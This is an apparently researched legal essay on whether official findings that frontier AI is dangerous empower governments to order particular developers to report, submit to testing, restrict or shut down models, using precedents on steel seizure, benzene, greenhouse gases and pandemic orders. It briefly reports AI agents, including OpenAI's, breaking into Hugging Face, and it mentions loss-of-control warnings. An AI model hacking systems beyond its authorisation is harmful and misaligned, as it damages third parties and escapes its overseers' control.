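# When a general finding of AI risk can authorise orders against particular developers

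## Findings, legal authority and compelled measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Governments and expert panels they set up have warned that these models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that humans might lose control of them. Governments have also started giving orders to the companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The legal question is whether an official conclusion that frontier AI is dangerous lets a government compel one particular developer to report, submit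 to testing, restrict a model or shut it down.

Public debate tends to confuse a finding of danger, a legal power to act and the measure that officials take. A *general finding* is an official conclusion that a whole class of things, such as a substance, a technology or frontier AI, is dangerous. Officials reach it without judging any one company or product. A *legal power* is permission, usually from a statute, for certain officials to give certain orders. A *compelled measure* is something a developer is legally required to do, from filing reports to withdrawing a model.

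Tobacco regulation shows that an agency can find a serious danger without having the legal authority to act on it. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and it issued rules on how companies could sell and advertise cigarettes. The Supreme Court struck the rules down in 2000. The justices accepted the danger, but the majority held that Congress had never given the agency power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009, but not the power to ban cigarettes outright.

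### What officials and experts have found about frontier AI

The broadest general finding is the second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the 100 or so experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. They covered deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider social effects such as mass job losses. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted that they recommended no policies. They did observe that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in real use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. This makes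 it harder to settle a dispute about a particular model by testing it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel, published a newer finding, its *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel's September paper on loss of control came much closer to a finding about one company. It discussed at length the July break-in at Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, by AI agents that included OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quoted the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

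American states have made findings too. California's legislators opened SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, by recording their concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through malicious use and malfunction. Governor Gavin Newsom went further on 18 September 2026 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals cite AI agents that hacked other companies and attempts to make bioweapons with AI products as raising "grave concerns about potential threats to public safety". The order instructs only state agencies and creates no rights enforceable against the state.

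None of these texts binds a developer by itself. The expert panels have no regulatory power. Recitals and legislative findings explain why officials acted, and a judge may use them to interpret the rest of a law, but the operative clauses impose the duties.

Expert findings may still matter indirectly. The law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary safety commitments, such as those six technology companies signed at the White House in September, can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. An expert finding could plausibly have the same effect, making it harder for a developer facing a negligence suit to argue that nobody foresaw the danger.

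### Three possible answers

The boldest position is that danger itself gives the executive the power to act. The US government came close to arguing this in 1952. During the Korean War the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and President Harry Truman, who thought a drop in steel production would undermine the war effort, ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take control of the mills. Truman could instead have ordered the workers back for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. The mill owners sued, and in the trial court a government lawyer told the judge that the limits on the president's power in an emergency were the ballot box and impeachment.

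The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him authority to seize the mills. Lawyers today mostly remember a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by granting that "comprehensive and undefined presidential powers" have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. He then sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

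- When Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its height.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on the circumstances.
- When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

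Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had legislated on seizures and left no room for this one. Under his scheme, only Congress can move an order from the last group to the first, however grave the danger.

The idea that emergencies create power survived 1952 in a narrow form. vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* records that Justice Tom Clark accepted extensive presidential authority in a "grave and imperative national emergency", and that Justice Harold Burton reserved judgment on an imminent invasion or attack. Clark still voted against Truman because Congress had set procedures for this sort of crisis and Truman had not followed them. This leaves room for presidential action in a sudden emergency that Congress has not provided for, but a warning that experts have repeated for years does not fit that description well.

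For AI, advocates of strong presidential action usually stop short of this answer. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That view leaves open which statute the president would use. Even the Commerce Department, in its letter to Anthropic, cited national-security authorities rather than relying on danger alone.

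A second answer is that every measure needs its own legal authority, however alarming the finding. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued this in *Kicking the Tires* in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of frontier models. They found no statute that would support such a review. Their main candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defence supplies. One part lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, another offers loans and grants for critical goods, and a third lets officials collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier read the third part as a power to inspect books and look for weak points in supply chains, which is much narrower than a power to make a company hand over a model for vetting. A Mercatus Center paper reached a similar conclusion about parts of President Biden's 2023 AI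 order, which had relied on the same Act.

The principle that every measure needs its own authority is sound, but their search for statutes was quick, and they called it preliminary. They dismissed two others, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, in about a sentence. Their shortlist omitted export-control law, which the Commerce Department most likely used against Anthropic five weeks later. Rozenshtein thought that use was at least facially plausible. The principle constrains officials less than it seems to, because there are so many statutes and officials are free to look for the closest fit.

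A general finding is enough when a statute attaches a class of measures to it. California's SB 53 is a mild example. Legislators judged frontier AI risky as a class and imposed publication and reporting duties on the developers that the law covers. Officials can enforce those duties without showing that a particular company's model is dangerous. This is also the best reply to the UN panel's worry that evidence will arrive too late, since legislators can impose light duties early, on general grounds, and those duties then produce evidence about particular developers.

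Most people who want a statute for frontier AI want more than reporting requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that government should be able to block the deployment of a model found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, attacked the administration for controlling releases without explicit authority from Congress. But he accepted that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and he wanted Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

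California's proposals of November 2026 are the most detailed. The Governor announced recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and an emergency shutdown power in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of control. The developer could challenge the order in court while it remained in force. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the threat had passed.

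Amodei's proposal and California's would both create a statutory power to shut down a model, but using it would require a judgment about that particular model. A general finding of risk would not be enough. California's plan needs legislation because the state has no such power today. Two months after Newsom set out his grave concerns in an executive order, his administration had to ask legislators for the authority to act on them.

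### Hearings and judicial review

If a statute does grant the power, whether the government must hear from a company before acting depends on the kind of decision it is making. In American law, the distinction between the kinds comes from two disputes over taxes in Denver.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908) the city had charged landowners for paving the street beside their property. They could file written objections but had no chance to argue their case. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process required a hearing with "argument and proof". In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty per cent, and an owner complained of having had no hearing. The Court rejected the complaint, reasoning that where a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each a direct voice is impracticable, and there must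 be some limit to individual argument "if government is to go on". Unlike the forty per cent increase, the paving charge depended on facts about each owner's land.

By this logic, a rule that every frontier developer must report incidents needs no separate hearing for each developer, while an order based on the failings of one company's safeguards ordinarily does need a hearing. The distinction is a little harder to apply to frontier AI because the American industry at the frontier is only five to ten firms, so a "general" rule might cover fewer parties than the Denver paving assessment did. The better test is probably the kind of fact at issue. If officials must decide something about Anthropic's filters, for example, Anthropic has evidence that nobody else has, and a hearing would let it present that evidence.

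A court reviewing an agency's decision under the *arbitrary-and-capricious* standard asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation that connects the facts to its choice. Under the *substantial-evidence* standard, which applies to formal proceedings and wherever a statute calls for it, the court asks whether a reasonable person could reach the official's conclusion from the record. Both standards are fairly deferential, so a judge who would have decided differently may still have to uphold the order. Congress can exempt an agency from these standards, and it has largely exempted export-control decisions.

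Courts are stricter about legal authority. For forty years they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given an agency. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for measures of vast economic or political significance. The Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions, and the litigation over President Trump's emergency tariffs raised the same issue for presidential orders.

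A government lawyer defending an AI order can expect some deference on whether the AI is dangerous, but very little on whether the statute authorises the order. Vetting every frontier model would invite a major-questions challenge because it is so broad. An order against one named model is easier to defend against that challenge but harder to defend on the evidence, since the government has to be right about that particular model.

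### How intrusive, how broad and against whom

Compelled measures differ enormously in what they cost a developer. Roughly from least to most intrusive:

| Measure | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Publish safety plans and tell officials about serious incidents | California's SB 53 |
| Audit and testing | Let outsiders examine its models and records | California's proposals of November 2026 |
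| Required safeguards | Show that it can shut a model down | The same proposals |
| Restriction | Keep a model from certain users, or limit one use of it | The Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Suspension | Take a model offline until the danger passes | California's proposed emergency order |
| Withdrawal or seizure | Give up the model, or control of the business | Truman and the steel mills |

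The measures do not increase evenly in severity. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the Californian experts would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would make the mildest measure noticeably harsher. The same experts would let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI. Although this is formally only a restriction, it could harm a company that relies on its own models for research more than a short suspension would. Anthropic's experience in June shows how an order about some users can lead to a shutdown for all of them.

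The word "scale" causes confusion in these arguments because people use it for the size of the feared harm, the breadth of the measure, and the size of the developer or model that a law covers. Several American texts define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, at more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A measure can cover anything from one model or one group of users to a whole industry. A California Assembly committee recorded an increase in SB 53's revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. An argument about one kind of scale doesn't carry over to another. The possibility that a catastrophe could kill thousands is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish whether to regulate every developer or whether a firm with $400 million in revenue can safely be left out.

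Lawmakers also have to choose what a law should attach to. Under use-based regulation the duties follow an application, such as AI in hiring or medicine. Under model-based regulation they follow a property of the model, usually the computation that went into training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for a third option, in which the duties follow the company. (This is the same Dean Ball who later looked for a vetting statute with Frazier.)

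Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules impose compliance costs on the businesses that adopt AI, which discourages adoption and so burdens developers anyway. They argue against model-based rules by citing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would come to cover far more than frontier models, and a later amendment tried to fix this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. Capabilities also depend increasingly on the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, and a threshold based on training measures neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a certain level. Regulators could then examine company practices, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or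 watches for sabotage by insiders.

A trigger based on a company's spending seems right for reporting and audits, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves emphasise helping policymakers understand the risks. It is less suited to harsher measures, because high spending is a reason to watch a company but is not evidence that a given model is unsafe. A small firm with a dangerous model would also fall outside the law altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on which duties to attach to their trigger, and they left some role for rules about models and uses. A power to suspend would need one of those rules, because officials would be switching off a model.

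## How findings on benzene and greenhouse gases led to binding rules

American officials have regulated whole classes of dangerous things for decades, under statutes in which Congress specified what should follow from a finding of danger. Much of the case law comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers workplaces, and the Clean Air Act. Under either act, an official's finding about a substance can lead to rules that bind thousands of companies nobody has investigated. The lawsuits have mostly been about how much the official must find first and how far the rules can reach.

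### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene is a common industrial liquid found in motor fuel, solvents and pesticides, and high exposures to it cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Industry groups sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers usually call the benzene case.

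OSHA had plenty of evidence that benzene was dangerous well above 10 ppm but very little about 10 ppm. It set the limit as low as industry could manage anyway, because its cancer policy presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible but not on whether 10 ppm was harmful. OSHA estimated that employers would spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. In the part of the refining industry that produced benzene, the cost came to about $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

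The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, though no single opinion had a majority behind all of it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, which relied on two clauses of the Act. One clause required OSHA to set the limit for a toxic material that best ensured, "to the extent feasible", that no employee would suffer material harm. OSHA took this to mean the lowest feasible limit. The other clause defined a safety standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens applied that definition to every standard and reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk under the existing limit before it could lower that limit. Stevens also doubted that Congress would have given OSHA such sweeping power over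 industry without a clear mandate, an early form of the reasoning behind the major questions doctrine.

Stevens gave two examples to explain what he meant by a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them. He did not require anything "approaching scientific certainty", and OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

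Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA did eventually meet Stevens's test, but it took most of a decade, which gave Marshall's objection some support. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit described it as undisputed, in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, that benzene posed significant health risks, yet the 10 ppm limit was still in force. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, after estimating that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand.

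A less famous passage of the opinion is probably more useful for AI. Stevens noted that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below whatever limit it could justify, to check whether it had set the limit correctly. OSHA later did something similar for cottonseed oil mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust there had biological effects like those of the dust in textile mills, which OSHA already regulated strictly. But according to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that the cottonseed industry posed a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. The experts still recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence. OSHA required the surveillance without the lower limits, and the D.C. Circuit upheld this in 1987.

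So a finding about cotton dust in one industry justified only the milder measure in another. A federal appeals court has since taken a similar idea much further. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk. In 2022 the EPA replaced its separate findings on the uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presented such a risk. It later banned 40 uses and put conditions on 13 others. The Fifth Circuit threw the rule out on 15 September 2026 in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. As the law firm Hunton's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* explains, the judges held that the EPA must make a separate finding for each use, that a risk above zero is not necessarily unreasonable, and that the restrictions may go only as far as necessary to deal with the risk. They also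 faulted the EPA for basing its short-term exposure limit on one study while discounting more relevant data.

The ruling binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit. Hunton, whose account is friendly to industry, complains that under the whole-chemical approach the EPA had found an unreasonable risk in every chemical it reviewed. But the complaint reflects a real problem with general findings. If one bad use out of fifty is enough to condemn a substance, officials learn almost nothing from the finding about the other forty-nine. A finding that frontier AI is dangerous because it could help someone make a pathogen has the same weakness if officials use it to restrict models that write advertising copy. One general-purpose model can do both, though, so its uses are harder to sort than a solvent's.

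### The greenhouse gas finding

The Clean Air Act comes closest to making a general finding trigger regulation automatically. Under section 202(a), the head of the EPA "shall" set emission standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that he judges contributes to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) separates this into two findings, that the pollution is dangerous and that the vehicles contribute to it. If the EPA makes both, it has to regulate.

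In 1999 nineteen organisations petitioned the EPA to use this section to regulate greenhouse gases. A year earlier, the agency's general counsel had written that the EPA had authority over carbon dioxide. In 2003, under a new administration, a new general counsel concluded the opposite, and the EPA refused the petition. The agency also said that regulation would be unwise even if it were lawful, partly because it might interfere with climate diplomacy.

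Massachusetts and other states sued, and in *Massachusetts v. E.P.A.* (2007) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Stevens, again writing the main opinion, held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act. The EPA could decline to regulate them only if it determined that they did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they did. The court did not accept diplomacy as a reasonable explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision*, the majority read "in his judgment" as leaving no room for policy considerations. Scientific uncertainty would excuse the agency only if it was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment about the danger.

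The EPA made both findings in December 2009. It concluded that six greenhouse gases endangered health through heatwaves, dirtier air, disease and extreme weather. They also endangered welfare, it found, by damaging farming, water supplies and coasts, among other things. The EPA drew mainly on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and two American scientific bodies. On the second finding, the Congressional Research Service reports that American vehicles produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 23 per cent of US emissions.

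Binding rules followed the finding within months. The EPA set the first carbon dioxide standards for cars in 2010 and for lorries in 2011. For cars, each manufacturer had to meet a fleet-wide average that depended on the size of the vehicles it sold. The EPA did not have to show that any manufacturer had done anything wrong or that a particular car was dangerous. This is about the strongest effect a general finding has had in American regulation.

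Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA*. The challengers argued that the EPA had handed its judgment over to outside panels. The court replied that weighing existing research is how science works, and that the agency did not have to prove established science again. It also held that the EPA did not have to set a numerical level of risk at which danger began. Both holdings would help a future AI regulator. The first would help it rely on a source such as the International AI Safety Report, and the second would help because nobody has a credible number for most of the risks in that report. The regulator would still need a statute worded as broadly as the Clean Air Act.

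### How far the finding could reach

The challengers had more success with their complaint about the consequences for factories and power plants. The EPA took the view that once its vehicle rules regulated greenhouse gases, emissions of those gases also counted in deciding which large stationary sources of pollution needed permits under the Act. Congress had set the permit thresholds at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. For soot or sulphur dioxide, those thresholds cover heavy industry. Carbon dioxide is emitted in much larger quantities, so the same thresholds would also have covered schools, hospitals and blocks of flats.

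The EPA projected that applying the statute's thresholds to greenhouse gases would raise applications for construction permits from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, the agency set new thresholds for greenhouse gases of 75,000 or 100,000 tons. The Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that it could not do so. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency may not replace clear numbers in a statute with its own, and that the absurd results were a sign that the EPA had misread the permit provisions.

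The ruling restricted the EPA less than this suggests. The justices let it impose greenhouse gas controls on plants that already needed permits because of other pollutants. Those plants accounted for about 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, while the extra sources that the EPA had wanted to include under its own thresholds accounted for only about 3 per cent. The Court narrowed the range of sources covered, although carbon dioxide poses the same danger whether it comes from a steelworks or a school. The fixed training thresholds that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised could also cover the wrong range of developers, and officials might then have no power to correct them.

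*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the kind of measure the EPA could impose. The Clean Air Act told the agency to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". Under President Obama's Clean Power Plan, the EPA decided that this system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar. It projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2030. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to choose the country's mix of energy sources. The majority did not deny that carbon dioxide was harmful or that the EPA could make individual plants run more cleanly. By analogy, an agency empowered to require safer AI models could probably insist on better safeguards, but it would struggle to defend a rule moving the whole industry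 from one kind of model to another.

### The rescission of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the EPA to review the 2009 finding. That August the agency proposed withdrawing it, disputing both its legal basis and its science. JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* reports that the proposal drew more than 570,000 comments. On 12 February 2026 the EPA announced that it was withdrawing the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. This ended manufacturers' emission targets and their duties to measure and report greenhouse gases, even for vehicles they had already built.

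The final rule rests mainly on legal arguments. The EPA now argues that section 202(a) gives it no authority to address global climate change. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* notes that the agency relies partly on *West Virginia* and on the 2024 ruling that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. The EPA also argues that its standards were futile because cutting emissions from American vehicles cannot materially affect the global climate.

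Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) object in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the EPA dropped the scientific case it had proposed but still relies on a scientific conclusion, that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. The criticism seems right. How much warming a standard would prevent is an empirical question, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA published no technical support document with the repeal. The futility argument is also hard to reconcile with *Massachusetts*, where Stevens, discussing whether the states could sue, wrote that agencies do not usually solve massive problems in one go. An AI developer could use the same argument against an order, saying that rivals would soon release something just as dangerous. If courts accepted it, officials would struggle to act against any single contributor to a shared risk.

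The first groups sued on 18 February, the day the EPA published the repeal, and a coalition led by Massachusetts followed a month later. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* records the latest step, an order of the D.C. Circuit on 5 October 2026. The judges refused young petitioners' request to suspend the repeal while the case continues. They also refused to pause the case so that the EPA could reconsider, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs. The repeal remains in force, and the court has not ruled on its legality. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

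The EPA estimates that the repeal will add about 8.3 billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions by 2055, almost exactly what the 2024 standards would have prevented. The agency's officials read the Clean Air Act as covering these gases in 1998 and 2009 but not in 2003 and 2026, although Congress had not changed the wording in between. If Congress attaches duties to a finding about frontier AI, it will have to decide whether an administration that dislikes the duties can remove them by withdrawing the finding.

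### Probability against severity

The phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" goes back to two appeals court rulings of the 1970s. This history matters for any danger that has not yet happened.

Reserve Mining, an iron ore company, was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres resembling asbestos, which were found in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. In 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to close at once, but the Eighth Circuit suspended his order within days. Asbestos was known to cause cancer when inhaled, but scientists could not say how dangerous it was to drink. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it still required the company to change. It held that a law against "endangering" health covered potential harm too, and that courts had to consider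 probabilities together with consequences. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land and refused an immediate shutdown that would have put about 3,000 people out of work.

The second case was about lead in petrol. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce it, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had to prove that lead from car exhausts was actually harming people. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that officials could find a danger in "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as in a greater risk of a lesser one. He took from *Reserve Mining* the principle that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be averted". The EPA could not rely on hunches or wild guesses, but it could draw conclusions from suggestive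 and incomplete research. Congress approved of the ruling and in 1977 rewrote the Clean Air Act's endangerment clauses to match.

Taken literally, Wright's principle makes the lowest probability at which officials may regulate (*p*) inversely proportional to the number of deaths that an event would cause (*H*). This means *p* × *H* is constant, so the threshold for regulation is a fixed number of expected deaths. A 1-in-10 chance of 50 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 50,000 deaths both come to 5 expected deaths, so officials could regulate both or neither.

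The two risks look less alike on other measures. Suppose that the probabilities are annual.

| | 1-in-10 chance of 50 deaths | 1-in-10,000 chance of 50,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 5 |
| Annual risk to each person, if only the potential victims are exposed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Annual risk to each person, if 340 million people are equally exposed | 1 in 68 million | 1 in 68 million |
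| Chance of seeing no such event in 30 years | about 4% | about 99.7% |

Stevens's odds in the benzene case were about the risk to one person, so the answer depends on who is exposed. If the potential victims are a known group, such as the workers at a plant, each person's yearly risk is far above one in a thousand for the smaller disaster and well below it for the larger one. If all Americans are equally exposed, the two risks are identical again, but each person's risk is so small that it might not count as significant. This seems like the wrong way to judge a catastrophe. The benzene test suits a steady hazard that kills workers one at a time, and Stevens had no reason to think about an event that might kill 50,000 people at once. But he said his requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", so a later court could adapt it.

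The last row of the table is the biggest problem for rare harms. Thirty years without a disaster would be good evidence against a 1-in-10 annual risk, but almost no evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk, and could not distinguish that risk from one in a million. Yet with 50,000 lives at stake, a 1-in-10,000 risk means 5 expected deaths a year, while one in a million means 0.05. An official applying Wright's formula could justify nearly any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, and a developer could dismiss nearly any rule by proposing a smaller probability, without either being able to prove the other wrong from the record.

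Wright probably did not mean his phrase as an equation, and judges have not used it as one. They would likely treat the two risks differently because the evidence would differ. They would expect accident records for the first, but would have to accept expert judgment and indirect evidence for the second. How readily they did so would depend on the statute. Under the Clean Air Act's forward-looking wording, the D.C. Circuit did not ask the EPA for a number. In the methylene chloride case, the Fifth Circuit refused to read any precautionary principle into the Toxic Substances Control Act.

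The precedents also suggest that stricter measures should require stronger evidence. Stevens would have allowed monitoring where a stricter exposure limit was not yet justified, and the Eighth Circuit ordered a gradual clean-up rather than a closure. Expert warnings of a rare but very large AI harm would more easily justify duties to test and report than an order to take a model offline.

Testing can also supply some of the missing record. Nuclear engineers estimate the odds of a meltdown that has never happened by studying the failures that would have to occur first, such as a broken pump or a lost power supply. Regulators could measure whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, how often its safeguards fail and how quickly its developer notices. Multiplying such numbers is risky because the failures may share a cause. Near misses can also help, but nobody can tell from one break-in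 at Hugging Face how likely an attack a thousand times worse would be.

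## Broad orders under emergency findings on evictions, vaccination and tariffs

In the Clean Air Act, Congress decided in advance what would follow from a finding of danger. Officials facing a new emergency often have no such statute, so they look for an older one with broad wording. The Supreme Court ruled on four orders of this kind between 2021 and 2026, three about COVID-19 and one about tariffs, and the government lost three times. In each case, the justices asked whether the statute covered the measure, and the majority did not dispute that there was an emergency.

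### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from certain rental homes for 120 days. When the ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed a broader one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass'n of Realtors v. Department of Health* (2021). The CDC reasoned that people who lost their homes would crowd into shelters or move in with relatives and spread COVID-19. The order took effect on 4 September 2020, and property owners and their trade associations sued that November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. U.S. Dep't of Health and Human Services*.

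The CDC relied on two sentences in a 1944 public health statute. The first lets federal health officials make regulations they judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The second lists what they may do to carry out those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures". Read alone, the first sentence could authorise almost any measure that keeps people apart.

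The case reached the Supreme Court twice. In June 2021 the justices left the moratorium in place by five votes to four. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, wrote in the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) that he agreed the CDC had exceeded its authority. He voted to leave the moratorium in place because it had only a few weeks left to run and the government needed time to hand out rental aid. He said any extension would need a new law. Congress passed none, but the CDC issued another moratorium in August. SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* describes it as limited to tenants who declared financial need and lived in counties with substantial or high transmission. The new moratorium still covered at least 80 per cent of the country.

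On 26 August the Court ended the moratorium by six votes to three. The unsigned majority opinion used the list in the statute's second sentence to interpret the first. Fumigating a building or destroying an infected animal acts on the disease directly, while an eviction ban affects its spread only indirectly, because some evicted tenants might move to another state and some of those might be infected. The majority asked whether, if that were enough, the CDC could also order free grocery deliveries for the sick, or free internet service so that people could work from home. Landlord and tenant law also belongs mostly to the states, and the majority expected Congress to be very clear before giving a health agency control over it.

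Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the words were broad enough to allow a pause in evictions, since they would support even greater restrictions. Quarantine, for example, is much harsher for the person confined. The majority, though, compared the kind of measure with those on the list and gave less weight to its severity.

When a court interprets a general power by the examples listed with it, nobody knows how closely a measure must resemble those examples. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for planes and trains, partly because she took "sanitation" to mean cleaning things. An appeals court later vacated her ruling because the requirement had already ended. Her reading seems too narrow, since a mask acts on the virus much more directly than a ban on evictions does. Similarly, if Congress let an agency order tests, audits, incident reports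 "and other measures" for frontier models, a developer would have a good argument that a shutdown was not among those "other measures".

### Two vaccination rules

On 13 January 2022 the Court ruled on two more responses to the pandemic. Both cases concerned whether a rule could take effect while the lawsuits continued, so the justices considered which side would probably win.

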